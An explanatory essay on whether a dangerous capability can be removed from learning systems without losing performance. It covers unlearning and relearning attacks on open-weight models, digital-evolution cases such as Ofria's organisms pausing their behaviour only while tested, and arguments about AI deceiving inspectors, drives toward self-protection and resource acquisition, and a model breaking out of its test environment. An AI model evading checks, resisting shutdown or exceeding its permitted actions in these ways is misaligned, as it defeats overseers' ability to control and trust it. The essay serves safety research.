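# Switching off a dangerous capacity in an adaptive system without losing performance

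## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary search program to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up, they disabled the arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, which should have left the arm able only to push. The search still found movements that hit the box in a way that forced the fingers open, so that the arm gripped it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes this case.

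Many people who build systems that learn or evolve want to take away one ability and leave the others alone. The ability is usually a dangerous one. A developer may want a language model that helps biologists and cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, or a self-improving program that cannot touch its own safety limits. Researchers and companies have often reported success. Their claim has three parts, and any of them can hold while the others fail:

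- The capacity is gone. A capacity is something a system can do, whether or not it is doing it now.
- The system performs as well as before on everything else.
- The capacity stays gone under pressure, which means anything that rewards its return: selection, further training, or a task that is easier with it.

Erasing a model removes the dangerous capacity along with everything useful. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents may retain all its information about them while remaining just as helpful on other subjects. A capacity can also be absent during a test and return a week later after a little more training.

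Whether a capacity has been switched off depends on how it is defined. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. By that definition, Ecarlat and colleagues switched off a mechanism but not the capacity to grasp. The arm could still grasp the box, and the search was likely to find a way to do so because an arm that holds the box can put it in more places.

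### Adaptive systems

An adaptive system changes what it does in response to results. Evolving programs are the oldest kind relevant here. A computer keeps a population of candidate programs, copies them with small random changes, scores each copy on a task and keeps the better ones. The selection rule determines which candidates survive. Nobody specifies how a candidate should earn its score, so one that scores well in an unforeseen way also survives.

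A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The prediction error is called the loss. After billions of these steps, the model has learned a great deal, but nobody can tell what it has learned by reading the weights.

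Pretraining is a model's first long training run, over general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, which developers use to make a model refuse certain requests, among other things. Companies get a growing share of their improvements from work after pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But fine-tuning works the same way whoever does it, so if a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run it and try to train a lost capacity back in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that the most advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

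Some programs also alter their own instructions while they run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the long history of this self-modifying code. The recent versions are agents, which are language models inside ordinary code that lets them use tools and act in steps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. A test scores each new version, and an archive keeps those that still run and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so all the gain came from changes to the code around it.

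### Where a capacity can be switched off

Before training, a developer can leave documents that teach the capacity out of the training data. After training, the developer can change the model's weights instead. Researchers use the term "unlearning" loosely for most methods that change the weights this way.

In an evolving population, the natural place to switch off a dangerous capacity is the selection rule. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at every mutation, timed the mutant in an isolated test and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. He had to revise the rule twice before it worked.

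A capacity can also depend on access. An agent that can write an email cannot send it without a network connection. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Blocking access leaves the system unchanged, so the block lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the developer's external filters, whereas a change to the weights comes with the model.

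The last place is the system's permission to change itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent of this kind may edit its prompts, memory, connections to tools or control logic, and a designer can lock any of these. Zhang and colleagues locked the archive and the rule for choosing which agents to modify next. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a successor system in which the procedure that makes the modifications can itself be modified.

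### Suppression, removal and withholding

A capacity can be absent from a system's behaviour for different reasons. Suppression leaves the capacity in the system but keeps it from showing. Removal takes out the parts of a trained system that carried it. Withholding means never giving the system the data or practice that would teach the capacity directly.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" for training a new model on data without the offending material, which is withholding in the sense just given. It does so because a trained model, unlike a database, has no entry for a document that someone can find and delete, so the only sure way to cancel the document's influence is to train again without it. Even that does not guarantee what the model will output. A developer could delete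 every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him, because the model generalises from the pictures that remain.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for producing a model that is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. Many methods given this label do something else. Some make certain answers less probable, some scramble the network's internal activity on certain topics, and others overwrite a fact or train the model to say that it does not know. People sometimes also apply the term to filters outside the model. All of these may be useful, but none shows that the capacity has been removed from the weights.

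The claim is also ambiguous about what should be removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates undoing the effect of particular examples from removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent. For a dangerous capacity, the target is the whole behaviour, because a model that has forgotten a hundred virology papers is hardly safer if it can still work out what was in them.

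Ordinary questions cannot distinguish suppression from removal, since both produce the same wrong answer or refusal. The test in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) takes an image classifier that has supposedly forgotten a class of objects, restores the internal features that the original network used for that class, and checks whether the classifier recognises the objects again. If it does, the unlearning only suppressed that ability. Another test is to fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the capacity returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had learned to refuse regained nearly everything within a few steps of fine-tuning on similarly constructed sentences, while models that had undergone unlearning regained less.

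### Functional entanglement

A dangerous capacity is easy to switch off if nothing else depends on it, but often something does. Functional entanglement means that the capacity and the useful task depend on each other, which can happen in three ways.

A dangerous capacity and the useful ones may share parts. If a freezer and a hall light are on the same fuse, removing the fuse to turn off the light also cuts power to the freezer. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so a change to the model's weights aimed at the hazardous part also affects the rest.

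Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this idea directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models on English Wikipedia, varying how far the training separated biology from other subjects inside the network. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model to try to remove its knowledge of biology. For the same loss of biology knowledge, damage to other subjects was about four times smaller in the best-separated models than in the most entangled one under two of the methods. Under the third, it was 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping margins of error. The training used to separate biology may also have changed other things about the models, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so neither can explain the difference.

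The task may also reward the capacity. Couriers paid by the parcel will speed even if their firm forbids it. The disabled gripper is another example, as are Ofria's organisms, which multiplied faster whenever a faster copier evaded his test. However thoroughly the designer switches the capacity off, this pressure remains until someone changes the task or how it is scored.

Finally, learning the task may also teach the capacity. Someone who has studied Spanish can read a fair amount of a Portuguese newspaper without having studied Portuguese. Roland and colleagues note that in biology, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that a harmful capacity can emerge from combining harmless pieces of knowledge, in which case there is no particular document to leave out.

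Roland and colleagues illustrate how large this effect can be. They trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out those about deadlines. It predicted deadline stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65% of the way through its training. This is an extreme case, because deadline stories use mostly the same English as other stories, but it shows why withholding data may keep less from a model than it seems to.

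### Three measurements

Testing the claim requires one set of tasks where performance should fall, called the forget domain, and another where it should stay the same, called the retain domain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They used viral proteins as the forget domain and all other proteins as the retain domain.

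The drop in score on the forget domain is the obvious measurement but the easiest to misread, because a bigger drop is not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that never saw the material will still get some questions right, so a score far below that level suggests blanket refusal or general damage. They want every such score compared with that of a model retrained without the data, or the nearest available substitute. Wybitul and colleagues similarly stopped unlearning soon after a model had become worse at biology than one trained without any biology.

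The drop on the retain domain measures the performance loss, and it depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks. The Wikipedia models lost more performance in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology, than in remote subjects such as history, so a retain test made up only of remote subjects will understate the loss.

The recovery cost is the data, computation or money needed to bring the capacity back. It means most as a share of what learning from scratch would take:

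recovery cost = training needed to regain the capacity ÷ training needed to learn it from scratch

For a neural network the unit is usually tokens or computation. In an evolving population it could be generations.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third measurement is necessary. Suppose two language models of the same size have each gone through a different unlearning method, and an untrained model of that size needs 100 billion tokens to reach 80% on the forget domain.

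| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain, before and after | 80% → 30% | 80% → 30% |
| Retain domain, before and after | 75% → 74% | 75% → 74% |
| Tokens needed to return to 80% on the forget domain | 100 million | 60 billion |
| Recovery cost | 0.1% | 60% |

The two models score the same on the first two measurements. But 100 million tokens could not have taught the subject to an untrained model, so Model A's weights must still have contained nearly everything the capacity depends on. Only Model B, which needed more than half the training an untrained model would need, had lost much of it.

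But reaching the target level with little training does not prove that a model once learned the skill and is hiding it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models that never practised replying to check. When they added the practice, these models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens needed from scratch, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting the earlier warm-up steps, because training on the rest of chess had prepared them. Models that had learned the skill and then lost it were 5 to 20 times quicker still. So Model A's 0.1% might reflect suppression, or it might reflect how much the rest of its training supplies. To find out, a tester would need to train a third model of the same size without the material and measure how much training it then needs to reach the target level.

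A finding that a capacity is hard to recover applies only to the recovery methods that have been tried. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens of fine-tuning in their main tests, which they describe as modelling an adversary with limited resources. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned for much longer, and still think that more efficient attacks may exist.

The dollar cost of recovering a capacity matters separately from the share of a training run it takes, since even a large share of a small run can be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues counted a capacity as recovered once the filtered model matched an unfiltered one of the same size. For their largest model, with 3 billion weights, that took less than $80 of computing.

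## Theoretical arguments over whether a capacity can be separated from the task

A developer who measures the performance loss learns what one method did to one system, but another method might have caused a smaller loss. Writers on AI disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable, and about whether a capable system will always regain a capacity that helps it.

### The price of a ban

Suppose a system can choose among many strategies, each of which earns a score on the task. Let V be the highest score among all the strategies, and V' the highest among those that don't use the dangerous capacity. Banning the capacity lowers the best score the system can reach by V − V'.

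Banning a capacity cannot improve the best achievable performance, because any strategy that remains after the ban was also available before it. The best achievable performance stays the same only if at least one of the best strategies never used the capacity. For example, a courier banned from the motorway loses no time if the quickest route runs through side streets anyway.

The performance lost by banning the capacity, V − V', also measures the pressure for the capacity to return. A system that keeps to the ban scores at most V', so it could gain V − V' by using the capacity again. If this difference is zero, the task provides no incentive to do so.

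The performance cost that a tester measures can differ from the price. A clumsy method may damage parts that the capacity shares with useful tasks, and then the performance cost is higher than it had to be. A ban can also raise the score of a real system, which rarely finds the best strategy, if it closes off a dead end where the search was wasting time. But the performance cost can also be low because the ban has a gap in it, as in this example with invented scores:

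| Strategy | Score | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden strategy | 10 | Yes |
| Close variant, just as harmful | 9.8 | No |
| Best harmless strategy | 7 | No |

The system switches to the variant, which still uses the capacity, and its score falls by 0.2. A complete ban would have lowered it by 3. A developer who looks only at the score sees that the system has kept 98% of its performance and may wrongly conclude that it hardly needed the capacity. Raising the penalty for the forbidden strategy makes no difference, because the variant never triggers it. A small drop in performance can therefore mean either that the task did not need the capacity or that the ban did not cover every way of using it. To find out which, someone has to look at what the system now does.

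### Bans with gaps

When programmers block one strategy, an AI may turn to a similar one that is still allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about advanced AI, calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. When they ban all known drugs, it plans to research a new one. When they ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish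 and appears safe. Later, when it is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Each patch removes the best strategy, and the next best tends to be similar because it works for the same reason. Similarly, when a law penalises a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest practice that is still legal.

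Yudkowsky expects the problem only when three conditions hold. The system has to be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion. The domain has to be too rich for anyone to list every neighbour of the banned strategy. Noughts and crosses is not, so a ban on the centre square has no gaps, because there are only eight other squares to check. And the designers have to be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess is rich enough but fails this last condition, because a program can be given an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching the definition of a good position. The robot arm with the disabled gripper meets all three conditions, since its search had a score to raise and its designers had not foreseen every way of raising it.

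The argument applies only to systems that maximise something. A commenter on the page, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, agrees that "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" is a hopeless design, so he doubts that sensible people will build it. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options, which he thinks they will.

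Yudkowsky doubts that a system can learn the idea behind a ban from examples, because even a one-word idea such as "poisonous" corresponds to a very complicated set of molecules. He would be wrong on this point, at least, if a developer taught a system a ban from a limited set of examples, made the system much more capable, and found that it still avoided variants that nobody had listed. He would rather list the strategies that a system may use than those it may not. Such a list excludes harmful strategies that nobody thought to ban, but it can only increase the loss of performance, because it also excludes any harmless strategy that it omits.

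A developer might instead train the system against the kind of thinking that leads to every variant. Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) explains why this could fail for deception. In his story, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and long instructions cause delays because the staff stop to inspect them. The AI would do better if it avoided the inspection, but its developers have trained it against deception, and this training shuts down any thought about avoiding the staff.

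Another part of the AI detects that a line of reasoning keeps stalling. Because abstraction has worked on other stuck problems, it translates this one into a network of points and weighted links with a goal state. Searching the network yields a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. The plan gets the long instructions past the staff, and nothing in the AI flags it as deception because the training never covered problems in this form. Extending the training to abstract networks might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

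Soares calls the story fanciful. Mark Xu, of the research group ARC, asked him why the AI would need such an elaborate way around the ban when a more mundane one should work, and Soares thought the question was fair. Xu also pointed out that many who want honest AI hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, which differs from penalising deception. Soares expects that as the AI becomes more capable, shallow training in honest reporting will break down in much the same way.

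The argument requires that deceiving the staff really does help the AI towards its goal, and that the AI has general problem-solving skills it can combine in new ways. It does not depend on the weekday or the network. If deception helps the AI, preventing it makes the AI less effective at pursuing its goal. Soares offers two solutions. One is to build the AI so that deception would never serve any of its goals, in which case preventing it would not reduce performance. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its skills to deceive, which he thinks would take a much deeper understanding of its reasoning than developers expect to need.

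He also predicts that switching off deception will look easy in less capable systems, which makes his argument hard to test. Researchers have tried to unlearn deception in a trained language model, but by his reasoning even complete success would be little evidence about a stronger model. Applying the same ban to a series of increasingly capable models would be more informative. If the ban held while the models became much better at finding new approaches to problems they were stuck on, his case would be considerably weaker.

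### Whether the task rewards the capacity

Removing some capacities may reduce performance whatever the task. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He later summarized the case for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a machine meant to play good chess can't play once it is switched off, so it should try to stay on.

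Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility of switching one off. He came close to ruling this out for self-improvement. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considered keeping a system away from its own machine code. He said that if changing itself would serve its goals, the system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. He then considered giving it a revulsion against changing its own code, but said it might build another agent to do the forbidden work, or add a layer of software on top of itself and modify that. He thought it better to accept self-improvement and concentrate on the system's goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found his arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to model them formally.

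A goal can reward only the actions that a system is able to consider. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post replying to Omohundro, argues that an optimiser's goals have no meaning outside the search space defined for it. For example, a chess program that searches through legal moves cannot choose to stop someone from unplugging it. This argument works well for such a program but poorly for an agent that can write and run code on the internet, because that agent's search space includes many actions its designers never considered.

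Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputes a different premise. He accepts that self-protection and the pursuit of resources serve some goals, but only those of indefinite scope and duration. A translation program's goal is to translate the sentence it is given. Taking over a data centre would not help it do that and would waste effort, so training for efficiency would tend to eliminate such plans. Banning the pursuit of power would therefore not reduce performance on a task like this.

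Drexler supports this with a theory from the other side of the debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it to show that a brilliant AI might have terrible goals, but Drexler observes that it equally implies a brilliant AI can have small ones. He thinks nearly all practical work, including developing new AI, divides into tasks of limited scope and duration. He therefore proposes replacing the single general agent with "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that do particular jobs. Developers can test each component separately, control what information it receives and run it from a fixed version that retains nothing between jobs.

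These systems can have broad knowledge. A good translation system has to know something about sport, chemistry and history, but it only turns one piece of text into another. This is an argument for separating knowledge from the pursuit of goals. It doesn't help a developer who is worried about the knowledge itself, since a translation system that understands the chemistry of nerve agents still has that knowledge in its weights. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could empower people who mean harm.

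A limited task can still reward misbehaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A test has a clear end, and the model did not need long-term power to finish it, but breaking out helped. The supplement treats such cases as a sign that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. These cases do not refute Drexler's point about resources and self-preservation. Refuting it would require a system that was trained only on short tasks and kept gathering resources it had no use for.

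People may also want work that has no natural end, such as a trading system that makes as much money as possible for as long as it can. Drexler calls money-maximisers a particularly difficult problem, and Omohundro's argument applies fully to them.

### Whether a system that cannot act falls behind

Some people would switch off the capacity to act altogether. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would carry out the best action itself. In most software the calculation and the action are separate steps, so a programmer can keep the first and replace the second with a report to the user.

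Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This is V ≥ V' again. Gwern grants that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that the best agent and the best tool are equally intelligent. To show that restricting an agent to a tool reduces performance, he needs further evidence, which he looks for in speed and learning.

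If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading system makes, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. A rival system without a supervisor doesn't have this limit.

For learning, Gwern cites a result on a toy problem in which a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reduce its error to ε, while one that takes examples at random needs on the order of 1/ε. For instance, a learner trying to find the point on a scale where the answer changes from no to yes can halve the remaining range each time if it chooses where to look, so ten examples narrow the range to about a thousandth. With random examples, it needs roughly a thousand. Gwern's other example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached a professional level by predicting human moves and a superhuman level by playing against itself.

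He concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation, and sometimes more data, to train, but he claims that they eventually perform better.

Most of Gwern's evidence about learning concerns actions that nobody fears. A network that chooses its own training images or plays Go against itself is acting in his sense, but neither activity lets it send an email or move money. A developer could allow both and still block action in the outside world. Blocking it would lose some of the gains he lists, such as those from running experiments and learning from users' reactions, but the loss may be much smaller than from banning every kind of choice. His claim about intelligence would look doubtful if a system that learned only by predicting a fixed body of data matched the best agents on hard problems with the same amount of computation.

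His economic prediction has held up well. Leading companies are building general agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to demand from their users. Drexler would accept some of these agents, because he counts an agent with a limited job as a service. He sees no compelling value in a single self-modifying agent that pursues open-ended goals. Part of his case was that training one undifferentiated system on everything from driving to witty conversation would bring little advantage over combining specialised components. Large language models have weakened that argument, since a single network trained on general text can now translate, write programs and hold a conversation.

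### A system that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without pursuing anything in it. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing one should prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to report a probability. They restrict both affordances and goal-directedness because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure should have a backup.

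The design combines a world model, which produces theories that might explain the data and weights each by its plausibility, with an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability by averaging over the theories. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.7 and gives an answer a 90% chance of being true, while a rival has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 20%. The system should report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This is the only correct number given the theories and their weights, so the system can't correctly report a different one because it prefers the effects. Bengio and colleagues add that more computing power should bring the network closer to this number. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation.

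Gwern thinks that training a system only to predict does not guarantee that it is safe. He was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model that had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues agree that a plain language model can serve as an agent if somebody writes a goal into its input. They propose that the system treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate statements, so that it could predict what a liar would write without lying itself.

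The guarantee holds only for a perfectly trained system. A real network will approximate the right probabilities, and it may miss a good theory altogether because the theory never came up in training. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the error and allowing a wider safety margin where it is large. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, as an election forecast can, so they would ask the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. If its errors still leaned consistently towards some outcome, that would be evidence that the system had a goal, which it should not.

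A user could also put the agency back. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The model needs no further training, so restoring agency takes almost no work. *Tools want to become agents* describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. A person asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The most powerful resource is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to set it to work as an agent.

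To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the probability of harm exceeds a set limit. They would use the same check on agents that other people build. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, a guard that estimates harm could stop the variant worth 9.8 even though no rule mentions it. But an agent under pressure would gain from any harmful action that the guard wrongly rated as safe, so they want the guard to be at least as capable as the agent. They acknowledge that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

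The 2025 Scientist AI proposal is a research plan and does not measure how much performance would be lost. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing leading model to act as a guard, which would leave the guarded agent's capacities intact. The full version would need training from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), published eight months after the proposal, picks Scientist AI as the most complete framework of its kind, but notes that attempts at safety by design mostly avoid neural networks or depart a long way from the usual recipe for the strongest models. Developers therefore cannot simply use their existing models to work out how much performance they would lose with Scientist AI.

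### The size of the price

These arguments establish what is possible, but not how much performance a given system would lose without the capacity. Gwern's proof holds whether the best agent is a thousand times better than the best tool or exactly as good. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect a close variant of a forbidden strategy, but the variant might score 9.8 or 7.1, and at 7.1 the system would gain little from it. Drexler shows that a translator has no use for power, but not how much of the economy resembles translation. Measuring the loss requires training or evolving the same kind of system with and without the capacity, and checking that the second version really works without it.

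## Experiments in digital evolution

Since the early 1990s, researchers have evolved programs that lacked some ability, either by design or because of a bug. Most digital evolution done for engineering selects candidates using a fitness function, a formula that scores each one. In other systems, which have no such formula, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves most successfully become common.

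A researcher who wrote a fitness function can rewrite it when candidates score well in an unwanted way. In a population of self-copying programs, selection pressure comes from competition among the programs, so the researcher can change it only by changing the environment they run in.

Many of the known cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Its organisers asked researchers for stories of surprising results and chose 32 from 90 submissions. The researchers described their own experiments, but few mentioned how often the runs were repeated.

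### A ban on copying faster

Charles Ofria ran his experiment in Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves and mutate. Avida's users get these digital organisms to do more than copy themselves by giving them numbers and speeding up the reproduction of any that do something useful with the numbers, such as adding two together (Discover, 2005). Mutations that help an organism perform a rewarded task therefore spread.

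Ofria was studying how organisms cope with frequent mutations. A lineage can do well under these conditions by copying itself faster or by becoming robust, so that mutations do it less harm. To study robustness, he wanted to keep copying speed constant, so he deleted any mutant that beat its parent in the isolated test. *Discover* described this set-up 13 years before the collection of anecdotes first appeared, so Ofria did not reconstruct it long afterwards.

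He expected copying rates to stay flat. At first they did, but then they began to rise. He eventually noticed that the isolated test always supplied the same numbers, and that some organisms had evolved code that stopped them copying when they received those numbers. They made no copies in the test, so the rule did not delete them. Back in the population they received other numbers and copied themselves faster than their parents had. The organisms needed no foresight for this, because mutants vary in how they respond to any particular input, and the rule deleted every fast copier except those that happened to stop copying during the test.

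Ofria then drew the test numbers at random, from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

An example with invented numbers shows why that worked. Suppose an ordinary organism leaves 2 descendants per round and one that performs a rewarded task leaves 4. A mutant that always performs the task reproduces faster than its parent in the test, so the rule deletes it. If 1,000 mutants each perform the task half the time, for instance only when the first number they read is odd, about 500 will perform it in the test and be deleted. The other 500 copy at their parents' rate in the test and return to the population, where they leave 3 descendants per round on average.

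| Invented figures | Ordinary organisms | Half-time mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the test | 1,000 (no mutation, so no test) | 500 |
| After one round | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| After two rounds | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| After three rounds | 8,000 | 13,500 |

The mutants lose half their number once and then gain in every later round, because their descendants are tested only if they carry a new mutation. Other proportions also work. A mutant that performs the task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p and then leaves 2 + 2p descendants per round. At p = 0.9, only one mutant in ten passes, but the survivors' descendants outnumber the ordinary organisms after four rounds.

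Ofria's last rule, which worked, was to track copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and delete, while it was running, any organism that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer get around the rule by copying slowly in one place and quickly in another, because he now measured them where fast copying gave them an advantage. Passing once was not enough either, because he measured them continuously. The rule also applied however an organism sped up its copying.

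This success needed constant enforcement. Mutations towards faster copying could still occur, and selection still favoured them, so there is no reason to think that the rates would have stayed flat if Ofria had stopped deleting organisms. The ban also involved a loss in the sense discussed earlier, because it gave up every gain that faster copying would have brought. Ofria did not mind, because he did not want those gains, but the loss would matter more to a developer who wants a system to keep improving.

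### Disabled arms and legs

In their experiment with the disabled gripper, Ecarlat and colleagues used a search method called MAP-Elites, which collects good solutions of many different kinds. They wanted controllers that would make a robot arm move a box to as many places on a table as possible. When the gripper worked, the search produced controllers that pushed the box, grasped it and threw it into a basket.

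*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the arm gripped the box without being able to open its fingers. The closed gripper first pushed the box towards the base of the arm. It then moved closer to the base and swept quickly across the table, hitting the box so that the fingers sprang apart and closed around it. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

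Disabling the gripper stopped the controller from opening or closing the fingers, but a hard enough knock could still force them apart, and they could still hold a box.

In Avida, Ofria's organisms resumed the behaviour he had banned, which was performing rewarded tasks and copying faster as a result, so he needed a better way to detect it. Ecarlat and colleagues' controllers never regained the power to open the gripper, but they found a new way to reach the same result. Monitoring the gripper's motor would not have helped, because it never moved. Ecarlat and colleagues would have had to lock the fingers or stop rewarding positions that only a gripped box can reach.

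In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen accidentally disabled a motor while evolving neural networks to steer OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm, to a target point in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that a bug had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks instead turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia swung the whole robot round. They repeated the movement until the arm reached the target.

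The factor of five is one of the few reported measures of the harm from losing a part in digital evolution. It measures the extra search needed to solve the task without the motor. The motor stayed off, so the figure does not measure the effort of recovery. The researchers investigated because of the delay. The finished networks still reached their targets, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have missed the fault.

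A system can adapt much faster if it has alternatives ready. Cully and colleagues (the collection dates their work to 2015) used MAP-Elites to evolve many different gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation, sorted by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. When a leg or motor broke on the real robot, it tried gaits from this set and was walking again in under two minutes. The search also found a gait in which no foot touched the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This counted as zero foot contact partly because the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had turned over.

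### Parts that do two jobs

A part can also be hard to remove because something else depends on it. The clearest case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* comes from Aevol, a system whose organisms have a simplified version of DNA. Frénoy and colleagues let the organisms secrete a molecule that helps every organism nearby but reduces the producer's own fitness. They kept this reduction small until secretion had evolved, then made it large enough that secretion was a disadvantage.

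Most populations quickly lost their secretion genes. Some kept them, and did so consistently when the researchers reran the second stage many times from the same starting population, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In these populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so that the same stretch of DNA coded for both. A mutation that changed secretion usually damaged metabolism as well. This functional entanglement through shared parts preserved secretion even though selection favored losing it.

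In another system, by Peter Krcah, mutations could shrink or move a body part but never delete it. One swimming creature had inherited a large block that got in its way. Over the generations, selection shrank the block to the smallest size allowed and moved it to where it interfered least, but it remained as a small fin on the creature's back.

Adrian Thompson found that even identifying the parts a task uses can be difficult. He evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because it had been relying on subtle electromagnetic influence between components. The wiring alone therefore did not show which elements were safe to remove.

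### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* explains that he started it with one program of 80 instructions in a shared memory with room for about 60,000. To keep programs from destroying each other by accident, he gave each one sole write access to its own block of memory, but any program could read and run another's code.

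Parasites exploited this gap, and changing a single bit could produce one. Tierra's programs locate code by searching nearby memory for patterns of markers. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changed the third marker of the first pattern, the two patterns became identical. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45 into its offspring.

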